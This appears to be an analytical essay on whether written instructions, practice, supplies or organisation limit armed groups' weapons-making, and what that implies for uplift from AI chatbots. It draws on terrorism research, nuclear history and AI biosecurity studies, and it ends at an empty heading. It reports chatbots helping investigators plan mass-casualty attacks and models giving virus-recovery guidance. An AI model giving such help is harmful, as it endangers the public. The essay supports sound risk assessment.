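# Are Written Instructions the Bottleneck? Evidence from Insurgent Weapons Innovation

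## What it means for instructions to be the bottleneck

Armed groups that fight states often make their own weapons. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) built mortars, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan built roadside bombs, and the Islamic State armed small, commercially available drones. Researchers ask how a group learns to make such a weapon, why many groups never succeed, and how a weapon or technique spreads from one group to others (diffusion). Written instructions are part of the answer, because some groups fail when no member knows how to build the weapon, although others fail even with a good manual.

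Which failure is more common now matters outside military history, because AI language models can easily write instructions and tailor them to the user. Such models are dangerous if attackers lack instructions, but less so if they lack something else, such as a supplier or a year of practice. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that four widely used chatbots helped federal investigators posing as ordinary users. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some use of AI. Neither case shows whether the help would have made an attack more likely to succeed.

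Biologists have had the same argument for longer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to what people can already do with the internet. It also reports a later analysis arguing that such assessments understate the risk because they overemphasize skills that people can't learn by reading.

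### Recipes and cooks

Codified knowledge is know-how that one person can write down and another can follow without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, which people gain by doing or by working beside someone skilled.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott held that cookery books contain the technique of cooking. As Falck summarises the idea in *Romanticism in Politics*, a reader can learn much of this technique by heart and apply it mechanically. A bread recipe might include the instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth, but someone who has made bread a hundred times knows what smooth feels like and what to do when the flour is damp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), he also held that rules are "abridgments" of practice, and that nobody can use them well without some experience of that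 practice. The same entry cautions that experienced people also get things wrong.

Brian Jackson and colleagues applied the distinction to armed groups in RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of how five of them learned. PIRA reportedly took its mortar plans from military reference books. Those plans were codified knowledge (RAND calls it "explicit"), and they were easier to get than the expertise needed to make mortars that worked and use them well. The group built up that expertise partly through its early failures. Jackson and colleagues conclude that few activities need only one kind of knowledge, and that a written source is usually just the first step.

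The line between tacit knowledge and knowledge that can be written down can move. Revill and Jefferson, writing about biological weapons, call tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept" and argue that information technology has partly eroded it. Experts can sometimes write down what they used to show, though RAND warns that this may take a lot of resources. Language models may reduce the resources needed. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers used models to turn the tacit knowledge of expert tutors into written guidelines, then randomly assigned novice tutors to different versions before they responded to students' mistakes. The paper concludes that models can explain what experts know better than the experts can. But these tutors worked only in text, so the result may not apply to manual work.

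People can also wrongly conclude that someone has captured tacit knowledge. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that engineers had built a master baker's skill into a home bread-making machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by making bread with and without a machine. They found that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success comes from what other people contribute, and the master baker does not need their help. Similarly, when an armed group succeeds with a manual, the manual may have worked because of what the people present contributed.

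### Bottleneck, baseline and uplift

A bottleneck is the input that would raise a group's capability most if the group had more of it and its other inputs stayed fixed. An input can be necessary without being the bottleneck. Bread needs water, but more water would not help a baker in a town with taps. Instructions could also be necessary but already plentiful, so a study showing that every successful group owned a manual would not show that access to manuals limited what groups could do.

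Bottlenecks also shift, so a claim about the bottleneck has to be about a specific group at a specific time. If a beginner has an oven and flour but no idea how to bake, a recipe will make the bread much better. A second recipe will add little, because by then the beginner is limited by a lack of skill. Some inputs can also partly replace others. A very good recipe with pictures may replace some practice, though it can't replace flour. Comparing one more recipe with one more sack of flour requires a common measure, such as the money or time each takes to get.

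Uplift is how much AI raises a person's or group's chance of success above their baseline, which is their chance using the internet, books and contacts but no AI. Suppose a novice, meaning a person without training or experience in the task being tested, bakes an edible loaf four times in ten with a cookery book and five times in ten with both the book and a chatbot. The baseline is four in ten and the uplift is one in ten. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same method to computer crime. It first estimates the risk with no significant use of AI, then the "marginal risk" that AI adds if every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. Where good instructions are already easy to find with a search, the baseline is high and a chatbot that writes more of them has less room to help.

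*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in contradictory ways. One RAND paper uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reserved it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies improvement, although a trial can find that AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

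### Four inputs

A group needs roughly four things to make and use a weapon: instructions, practice, supplies and organisation. Instructions are codified knowledge in any form, such as manuals, plans, videos or a chatbot's answers. Practice is the tacit knowledge that members gain by building, testing and using the weapon, and recruits who have done the work before bring some of it with them. Supplies are materials, parts and tools, and the money to buy them. Organisation covers leadership, division of labour, a safe place to work, and a way to pass on lessons before the people who learned them die or go to prison.

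Organisation is the least obvious of these, and the one RAND's study covers most. Jackson and colleagues break a group's learning into acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it. A group can acquire knowledge well but do the other three badly. If the fighters who see a weapon fail never speak to the engineers who made it, the next one may fail the same way.

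The terrorism researcher Dass divides the list differently. Dass's model, summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), separates internal factors (goals, leadership, ideology and technical capacity) from external ones such as knowledge transfer, foreign support and the general progress of technology. Dass also stresses territory, which lets a group experiment and then scale up what works. Territory doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four categories, because a group needs organisation to hold it and much of the benefit is room to practise.

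Policing can also affect which input is scarce. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Michael Kenney writes that militants in Britain and Spain need practice to become competent, but that practising exposes them to surveillance. Reading exposes them much less. Vigilant policing therefore makes practice scarcer while leaving instructions nearly as easy to get, so the bottleneck in a policed city may differ from the one in a war zone.

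### The ideal test, and why wars rarely provide it

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher takes a hundred armed groups alike in size, skill, funds and enemy, gives better instructions to fifty chosen at random, and changes nothing else. If the weapons of those fifty then work more often than those of the other fifty, instructions were limiting them. To show that instructions were *the* bottleneck, the researcher would also have to test extra practice, extra supplies and better organisation separately, each at a comparable cost, and compare the gains.

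Nobody will run that experiment. The closest alternative is a laboratory trial such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet.

In wars, the inputs tend to arrive together. According to RAND, Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, got antitank missiles from its state sponsors along with training in how to use them. Any later improvement could have come from the missiles or the training. Using the missiles as taught also left the group's fighters vulnerable, and they changed their methods. Groups also choose which inputs to seek. A well-run group is more likely to collect manuals and more likely to succeed for other reasons, so manuals and success will be correlated even if the manuals have no effect.

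Comparisons between groups are also prone to contamination, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to a trial. Contamination means that people in the control group get hold of the treatment. This happens often in war through diffusion, because a design that helps one group soon reaches its neighbours. The enemy also responds with countermeasures, which are equipment or tactics meant to make a weapon fail. A good countermeasure can lower a group's success rate even while its builders are getting better.

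Each view predicts a different pattern. If instructions are the limit, capability should jump soon after a good manual begins to circulate, even in places that no experienced builder has visited. If skill depends on practice, it should travel with people and fade when armies kill or capture them. If supplies are the limit, capability should fall when a border closes and rise when a shipment arrives. If organisation is the limit, groups with territory and specialised units should pull ahead of others that have read the same files. These patterns overlap, and a single war can show more than one of them.

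### Three bodies of evidence

The largest body of evidence comes from roadside bombs. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and then fought Sunni insurgents and Shia militias until American troops left at the end of 2011. In Afghanistan, the Taliban and their allies fought American, NATO and Afghan government forces from 2001 until the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. In both wars the insurgents relied heavily on the improvised explosive device (IED), a bomb made outside regular arms production and often placed beside or under a road. The wars were long, many separate groups took part, and the armies under attack kept count of attacks. Research was slower to start: *Human and Social Forces in the Spread of the IED Threat* (Ackerman and Sorrells, 2009) records that when a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland held a workshop on the spread of IEDs in November 2008,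 more than five years into the Iraq war, one of the workshop's aims was still to prepare for future work.

The Islamic State is a jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and lost the last of that territory in 2019. During those years it used small drones for filming and attack, most visibly in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes a specialised drone unit within the group's committee for military manufacturing, and efforts to recruit people with backgrounds in science and engineering. For a time the group was far more organised than most armed groups ever are, which makes it a useful but unusual case of an organisation using a new weapon.

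Ukraine's workshops build and modify first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. Volunteers, companies and military units set up many of these workshops after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Unlike insurgent cells, the workshops can recruit and buy parts openly and test what they make without fear of arrest, though they have to worry about Russian strikes. They therefore show what happens when secrecy and policing are not the constraint. Whatever still slows them would probably slow a hidden group more, but their successes are a much poorer guide to what such a group could do.

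### Weak points in the evidence

Failed efforts leave few records. A cell that gives up after a month of useless prototypes may never appear in any database, and RAND points out that when analysts do hear of a failure, sabotage they don't know about may have caused it. Research design can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose groups with a reputation for innovation and did not examine poor learners in detail. That was reasonable for a study of how learning works, but it seriously limits what the study can show about the bottleneck, because researchers need to see the groups that had instructions and still failed.

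Captured documents are a partial and probably biased sample, because soldiers find only what a group wrote down and failed to destroy. RAND found that groups with safe havens were more willing to keep archives, so groups that held territory are probably overrepresented. Documents also record codified knowledge far better than tacit knowledge. Soldiers can capture a manual but not the corrections an experienced builder made to a beginner's work, so anyone relying on the files alone will tend to overrate the manual.

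Testimony from former fighters can fill some of that gap, but it is hard to check. Prisoners may play down or inflate their own roles, and even people with no reason to lie misremember how they learned things. During five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, Kenney interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and compared their accounts with court papers, news reports and interviews with police and intelligence officials. Few researchers studying wartime bomb-makers can do as much, because the workshops are gone and many of the witnesses are dead.

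Most of this evidence also concerns groups, while much of the worry about chatbots concerns individuals. RAND cautions that ideas such as organisational memory do not apply to a person acting alone, who still has to learn everything the task requires. Instructions might matter more to a lone novice, who has no engineer to ask, than to an insurgent army. They might also matter less, because nobody is there to supply what the instructions leave out.

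## The case that written instructions are the limit

The view that written instructions are the limit best fits would-be attackers who have time, money and a motive but no relevant skills. Home-made weapons often use ordinary goods with legitimate uses, so sellers can't easily stop every dangerous customer. Any large country also has a few people willing to kill strangers. On this view, a lack of correct information holds most of them back, because a novice who gets one step wrong ends up with a device that fails or injures its maker.

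Instructions also spread more easily than the other inputs. A trainer can teach only one class at a time, and two cells can't use the same sack of material. A document costs almost nothing to copy, so one skilled author can help thousands of strangers, even after the author is in prison or dead. Even a guide that only slightly raises each reader's chance of success could do a lot of harm in total.

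*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in language models, responds to the usual objection that materials and equipment are the real obstacle to building biological weapons. It argues that equipment shortages may not last, because automation and outsourcing are making laboratory work easier to get done. It adds that knowledge can itself ease a shortage, and that knowing about more dangerous weapons raises the expected harm even if other obstacles remain. The argument about automation and outsourcing is a forecast. The argument that knowledge can ease shortages makes the bottleneck harder to identify, because someone who learns a new way to get supplies has gained both knowledge and access to materials.

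### Yeager on the Boston bombing

On 15 April 2013, two brothers set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Kirk Yeager, an FBI explosives scientist, wrote an essay for the first anniversary called "The Burden of Knowledge". According to a summary in ChemistryViews, Yeager wrote that the brothers got their technical insight from an article in an online magazine. He argued that such articles and videos teach the best bomb makers nothing new but give non-experts the details they need. He asked scientists to think harder about what they publish and where, and to assume that everything in the open literature will reach someone who wants to do harm.

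Yeager's argument is therefore about beginners and has little bearing on an insurgent army with its own engineers. For beginners, the Boston case is fairly good evidence that a written source can be enough for a simple device. It can't show how often such a source is enough, because nobody knows how many other people read the same article and failed or never tried.

Ten years later Yeager was the FBI's chief explosives scientist and still stressed access to knowledge. In A&E's *Deconstructing Bombs with an FBI Explosives Scientist* (2024), Yeager called this access "the big change" that technology had brought, and compared bomb-making with car repair and cooking, which people also learn online. But Yeager also described a programme in which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security teach sellers of chemicals to notice suspicious purchases. The programme's focus on supplies doesn't show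 that the FBI thinks they are the bottleneck. The agencies may focus on supplies partly because a shop can still refuse a customer after too many people have copied the instructions for anyone to recall them.

### Brent and McKelvey's lone attacker

The biologist Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They say that AI safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking whether each could be put into words. They list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and argue that language models can describe all of them. They also report conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering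 a live virus from synthetic DNA, but they did not test whether a novice could follow that guidance at a laboratory bench.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is the kind of assessment Brent and McKelvey dispute. It found that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. It also pointed out that information is only one part of a chain that includes physical testing and release. Their case against tacit knowledge partly answers the second point but does not address the first, which is about what people could already find.

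Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who killed 77 people on 22 July 2011 with a bomb in Oslo and then a shooting on the island of Utøya. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a detailed commentary on their paper, they devote a whole chapter to how he built the bomb. Breivik had no scientific training, worked alone and relied heavily on online sources. Brent and McKelvey rate the work as more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. If they are right, the case seriously weakens the idea that a beginner must learn this kind of work alongside an expert.

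The same chapter also shows how much Breivik had to do besides read. According to the commentary, his notes describe choosing between alternatives as circumstances changed, working around practical constraints and repeatedly fixing unexpected problems. The example shows that one determined person could get the necessary practice without a teacher, but it doesn't show that the task required no practice. It is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because the attacker succeeded.

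Breivik had other advantages. Feldman (2015), reviewing *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process*, a book by the Norwegian researchers Cato Hemmingby and Tore Bjørgo, notes that the preparations took several years. Breivik rented a farm as cover and acquired the bomb-making materials legally. Someone with the same documents but only a month and a shared flat would have been in a much worse position.

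Breivik's testimony in court is even harder to reconcile with the view that instructions were the limit. Breivik originally planned three bombs but cut the plan to one, telling the court that building one was "much more difficult than I had thought" and that there was not enough raw material for three (NewsInEnglish.no 2012). A live report of the trial, archived on News Sniffer, records Breivik's complaint that Norwegian and European regulations had made supplies hard to get. This testimony needs some caution, because Breivik used the complaint to present the shooting as something the authorities had forced on him.

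Even so, Breivik claimed to have studied more than 600 bomb-making manuals. Another manual would hardly have helped him build a second bomb, but more material might have. Instructions may well have been the bottleneck when he began and knew nothing about explosives, but they almost certainly were not by the summer of 2011.

Brent and McKelvey have not persuaded everyone who writes about AI risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a framework for judging the risks of AI models that anyone can download, still grades would-be attackers on tacit as well as written knowledge. It relies partly on work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, citing her for the view that tacit knowledge is a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

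### Two pairs of attacks

In September 2026 Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, applied the argument to ordinary terrorism. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Brobst argues that AI companies guard against weapons of mass destruction but do too little about guns and conventional explosives. The article compares the Boston bombing, which killed five people by Brobst's count, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It also compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130. Brobst attributes the differences in death toll largely to "knowledge, planning, and logistics", and thinks AI can help with all three.

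The article goes further in comparing Boston and Oklahoma City, and attributes the higher death toll in Oklahoma City to "superior access to information". But its account lists several other differences. The Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training as well as manuals, and they used a far larger bomb, so they had more practice and more supplies. They also attacked an office building, part of which collapsed, while the Boston bombs went off in an open street. Any of these could account for much of the gap in deaths.

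Both pairs of bombers also had written instructions, and the Boston brothers probably had access to more of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) records that within hours of the Oklahoma City attack, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. By 2013 such information had circulated online for eighteen years, and the internet had grown enormously. If access to information explained the death tolls, the later attack should have killed more people. Brobst could reply that the brothers chose a poor source, but that would explain the difference by how they searched and judged what they found.

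The other comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions either. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while the Islamic State sent several coordinated teams to Paris. There were more attackers in Paris, they had an organisation behind them, and some had fought in Syria. A chatbot might help a couple draw up a better plan, but it can't provide the people for several teams.

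### The American law on teaching bomb-making

The Oklahoma City bombing also led Congress to consider making it a crime to teach bomb-making. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban in 1995 and the Senate approved it, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a request for a Justice Department study. The department's April 1997 report, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that anyone interested "can easily obtain detailed instructions from readily accessible sources", including legitimate reference books. It also found circumstantial evidence that defendants in a number of cases had relied on such material. The department supported a law, and Congress passed one in 1999.

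The statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Someone who does any of these things commits a crime if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or know that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

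The law includes intent and knowledge requirements because the First Amendment protects free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they aim to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Justice Department concluded that the government generally can't punish people for spreading true, lawfully obtained information, even if it is dangerous. The government has much more freedom to punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as helping a particular person commit one.

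The law does not show that Congress considered instructions the bottleneck. Congress already had a report that they were plentiful, and the law leaves a manual on a library shelf legal. A legislature can punish people for helping with a crime without believing that such help is scarce. The word "demonstrate" also extends the law to hands-on teaching, which can pass on tacit knowledge, so Congress did not single out written text.

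Prosecutors have used the statute partly to reach people they consider dangerous. Salon's *How to build a nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from the book *The Wrong Hands*, objects that the statute allows cases built on suspects' conversations and collections of manuals, without any specific plan of attack. In one of the book's examples, prosecutors charged a 21-year-old who had posted a link to a bomb-making text on a jihadist forum. They dropped that charge in a plea bargain, and he received eight and a half years for other offences. The link was useful evidence of what he wanted, but the law did not require prosecutors to prove that it made any reader more capable.

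### Necessary or scarce

The Justice Department's report addresses two claims that people often confuse: that attackers use instructions and may be unable to do without them, and that instructions are hard to get. The department accepted much of the first and denied the second. Reed (1996) warns about such books in the title of *Publishing Do-It-Yourself Munitions Books Increases the Risk of Terrorism*, yet the article's official abstract begins by noting that there is "no shortage" of the information. Both statements can be true, because attackers can need instructions that are easy to get.

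A necessary input is a bottleneck only when it is scarce, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in each of two countries 100 people want to build a weapon. Twenty of them have everything they need except a sound guide, and the other 80 lack something else. In the first country 90 per cent of people can find a guide, and in the second only 10 per cent can. If finding a guide has nothing to do with having the rest, 18 people succeed in the first country and two in the second. If everyone had a guide, successes would rise to 20 in both countries. Nobody in either country can succeed without instructions, but providing them helps nine times as many people where they were scarce.

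Brent and McKelvey use Breivik's case to show that published text can carry an untrained person through a difficult technical project. But Breivik did this in 2011, years before chatbots, with material that was already online. The more strongly his case shows that text can be enough, the more it raises the baseline of what people could already do without a chatbot.

Breivik's manifesto also provides a rough test of scarcity. It included an account of the bomb-making, written partly as guidance for others, and Breivik emailed it to 958 people before the attack. If many people with similar views had lacked only instructions, some of them should have followed. *Breivik's Long Shadow*, a 2021 article in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, looked at the main cases in which Breivik's name came up over the following decade and found that his tactical influence on later far-right attacks was limited. This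 is evidence against scarcity, but it isn't decisive, because later attackers may have preferred guns or found materials harder to buy.

Whether instructions are scarce also depends on the reader. Breaking Defense gives the hypothetical example of militants in Africa who capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate. The manual is in Russian and they read Bambara, a language of Mali, so they can't use it until someone translates it. A novice with a hundred guides in the right language can be in a similar position, because some contain errors and the novice can't tell which. Breivik's 600 manuals suggest that text was plentiful, but perhaps also that he didn't know which to trust.

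In its most defensible form, the view is that text is abundant, but correct text that a particular reader can find, understand and recognise as correct is scarce. If so, a translator or a reliable adviser could raise a beginner's chances without adding any new facts to what is already public. This version is harder to prove, because counting the manuals online cannot settle it.

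## The case that hands-on practice is the limit

If practice is the limit, most failures happen when readers try to carry out a correct guide, and the practice that would prevent those failures takes time, materials and somewhere private to work.

### Techne and mētis

The political scientist Michael Kenney made this argument about Islamist militants, using the Greek words techne and mētis for two kinds of knowledge. Techne is codified technical knowledge that is the same everywhere, so a recruit can get it from a manual or an instructor. Mētis is the knack people acquire by doing something repeatedly in a particular place.

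Mētis includes local knowledge as well as hands-on skill. In an article for the National Institute of Justice, Kenney describes two veteran jihadists, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally wanted them as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they struggled even to rent a flat in southern California. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years and spoke English. Neither a bomb-making manual nor practice at making bombs would have helped al-Hazmi find a flat, so some of what Kenney calls mētis is experience of ordinary life in the target country.

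During fieldwork in Britain and Spain, Kenney interviewed "many" militants and "dozens" of police officers and intelligence analysts, but gives no total. Kenney cites the interviews anonymously, which protects the people who talked but prevents others from checking what they said. Such interviews can show how militants think they learned, but can't measure how much a month of practice raises the chance that an attack works.

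Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded that the internet spreads plenty of techne but is a poor way to pass on experience. Kenney thought this was one likely reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the web for training. But Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, found that al-Qaeda had made few organised efforts to train people online. Sympathisers kept up a "resource bank" of documents, but hardly anyone was teaching. So online training may have achieved little by 2010 because it can't work well, or because few people had seriously tried it.

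Stenersen's later *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* argues that the online material has since become better at teaching, which makes self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. The paper calls live instruction over the internet a potentially powerful method that jihadists have not fully exploited, and says that researchers know little about what happens on encrypted apps. So even if Kenney's conclusion was right about the internet of 2010, it may be a poor guide to the internet today.

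### What manuals get wrong and what they leave out

Many of the manuals were also bad. Capital News Service (2010) reported a talk in which Kenney said that "page after page" of the material contained glaring errors. One manual ran several recipes together, so readers could not tell where one ended and the next began. In *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, criminology researcher Daniel Levenson similarly notes that some older printed manuals emphasized ideology over technical accuracy.

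Errors in manuals are weaker evidence for the practice view than they first appear, because they are faults in written knowledge that a better author can correct. If those readers would have succeeded with correct manuals, then poor instructions held them back. Practice matters here mainly because experienced builders spot mistakes that novices miss. Kenney accepted that more accurate material would eventually reach extremists, but argued that they would still have to "put the book down" and practise.

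Omissions are harder to fix. According to the intelligence firm RANE (2006), jihadist training texts stressed watching a target and listed what to find out, but did not teach readers how to do it without attracting attention. An author could probably write down some of that, but much of it depends on the street and on who is watching, which no author can know in advance. RANE drew its examples from operations that the authorities had broken up, so they don't show how often people with equally poor skills escaped notice.

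### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins had already found that written accounts could fail even experts. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) followed physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He then interviewed people at five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge by whether the laser worked.

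Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

The result is striking because these were professional physicists with proper equipment and no need to hide from the police. But Collins found several reasons for it, and not all of them involve skills that are hard to put into words. Some authors deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In other cases, the builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for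 the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be very precise. One group then found the machining impossibly difficult, but a British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000. A published statement that the shape didn't need to be precise might have saved as much.

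Collins admitted that the case was unusually favourable to the argument. The field was new, so the physicists had not picked up its habits as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. A dozen laboratories are enough to show that competent people can fail when working from written sources, but too few to show how often this happens.

### Nuclear weapons design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing these weapons depends on knowledge held by people. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention.

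The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected to need a few dozen people, because they thought the design work would be fairly simple once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, and many of the hardest problems were practical engineering ones, according to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models could not replace judgement, which they had developed through tests and by working beside experienced colleagues.

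The spread of nuclear weapons gives a rough test of how much a stolen or borrowed design helps. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in June 1945. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi note that copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master part of it, and one official said that having instructions doesn't mean you can succeed on the first try.

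These delays are suggestive, but they had several causes, and MacKenzie and Spinardi list many of the problems with this evidence themselves. Nearly every country had to produce its own nuclear material while working on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The missing knowledge might have been written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. Some designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to say that computers were no substitute for tests. But the few laboratory members who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

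A cleaner comparison comes from the United States, which set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. According to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and to a superpower's money and materials, yet their first two tests failed badly. However, they were deliberately trying designs unlike those of Los Alamos, and a faithful copy might have worked.

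Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with earlier designers, but they had thousands of staff and years to rediscover what they could not read. A small cell hiding from the police has neither, although it is attempting something far simpler. The nuclear cases therefore show fairly convincingly that having a design is not the same as being able to build it, but they are weak evidence of how much practice a home-made bomb requires.

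### Plots that failed

Kenney compares the suicide bombings in London on 7 July 2005, which killed 56 people including the four bombers, with the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. Kenney describes the 2005 bombers as petty criminals, while medical doctors were behind the 2007 attacks. A good education evidently doesn't replace practical experience. But two of the 7 July bombers had also trained in Pakistan, so the groups differed in more than schooling. Official British inquiries disagreed about what the training had contributed. One found it likely that someone experienced had advised the bombers, while another judged that the work did not require much expertise.

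On 21 July 2005, two weeks after the 7 July bombings, four men tried to set off bombs on three London Underground trains and a bus, but the devices failed and nobody died. The group's leader, Muktar Said Ibrahim, had been in Pakistan the previous winter at the same time as two of the 7 July bombers, and prosecutors said he had gone there for jihad. Both groups therefore had a leader who had recently returned from Pakistan, but only the first group's bombs worked. This fits the idea that bomb-making is a skill in which small mistakes have serious consequences, but it also suggests that a trip abroad is a poor measure of skill.

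Faisal Shahzad's failed attack counts more directly against the idea that training is enough. On 1 May 2010 he left a car bomb in Times Square, where it smoked but did not explode. He had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, and when he pleaded guilty that June, he said he had spent about 40 days with the group, including five days of explosives training.

Kenney's distinction can account for this, because an instructor can teach techne just as a manual can. Kenney also writes that militants worried about detection sometimes let trainees fire weapons or detonate bombs only on the last day. A recruit can finish such a course with a lot of instruction but very little practice. Shahzad worked in the United States months after his training, with no instructor to check what he built. Insurgents in Iraq, by contrast, worked near experienced bomb-makers and could learn from one attack to the next.

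The explanation is plausible, but no case can count against it if researchers assume that every trained attacker who fails had too little practice and every self-taught attacker who succeeds practised alone. To test it, they would have to decide beforehand how much practice is enough, perhaps as a number of supervised test builds, and then see whether the people who reached that number did better.

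Attackers can sometimes succeed with very imperfect mētis. In the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), Kenney says that basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" ran through both the 2004 Madrid train bombings and the London bombings of 7 July. Both attacks still killed dozens of people or more. Kenney cites the mistakes to make a different point, that the media exaggerate terrorists' abilities.

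### Trained and untrained plotters

Comparing many plots is more useful than citing individual ones, which can support almost any theory. Hegghammer's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* compiles data on 106 jihadist attacks and plots in North America, Western Europe and Australia between 1990 and 2010. At least 107 of the 401 plotters, or about 27 per cent, had previously gone abroad to train or fight.

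In The Monkey Cage's *Jihadi foreign fighters* (2013), Hegghammer reports that plots involving returned fighters were twice as likely to kill as plots without them. *Effects of terrorist veterans returning to the West from foreign wars*, a summary of the research, adds that veterans were more likely to complete their attacks. This is some of the best evidence for the practice view because it includes foiled and failed plots as well as famous successes. Hegghammer also found that at most one in nine foreign fighters came back to attack, so those who did were a small and probably unusual minority.

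That selection makes the doubling hard to interpret. People who go to a war zone and return to plot an attack may be more determined and better connected than those who stay at home. Hegghammer describes them as "entrepreneurs" who start plots, which suggests some of their advantage lay in leadership. The data also count training and fighting together, so they don't distinguish a week of lectures from a year at the front. Most plots of the period killed nobody, so the comparison rests on a fairly small number of lethal attacks.

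The result also seems to conflict with Kenney's claim that guerrilla experience doesn't transfer well to Western cities. Both could be right, because Hegghammer's fighters came from the West. They already knew how to live there without standing out, as the 7 July bombers did, and may have needed only technical training from abroad. Levenson's observation that successful attackers usually combined several ways of learning fits this explanation. If so, the doubling measures what training adds for people who already have local knowledge, and someone new to the country might gain much less.

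### Two meanings of "tacit"

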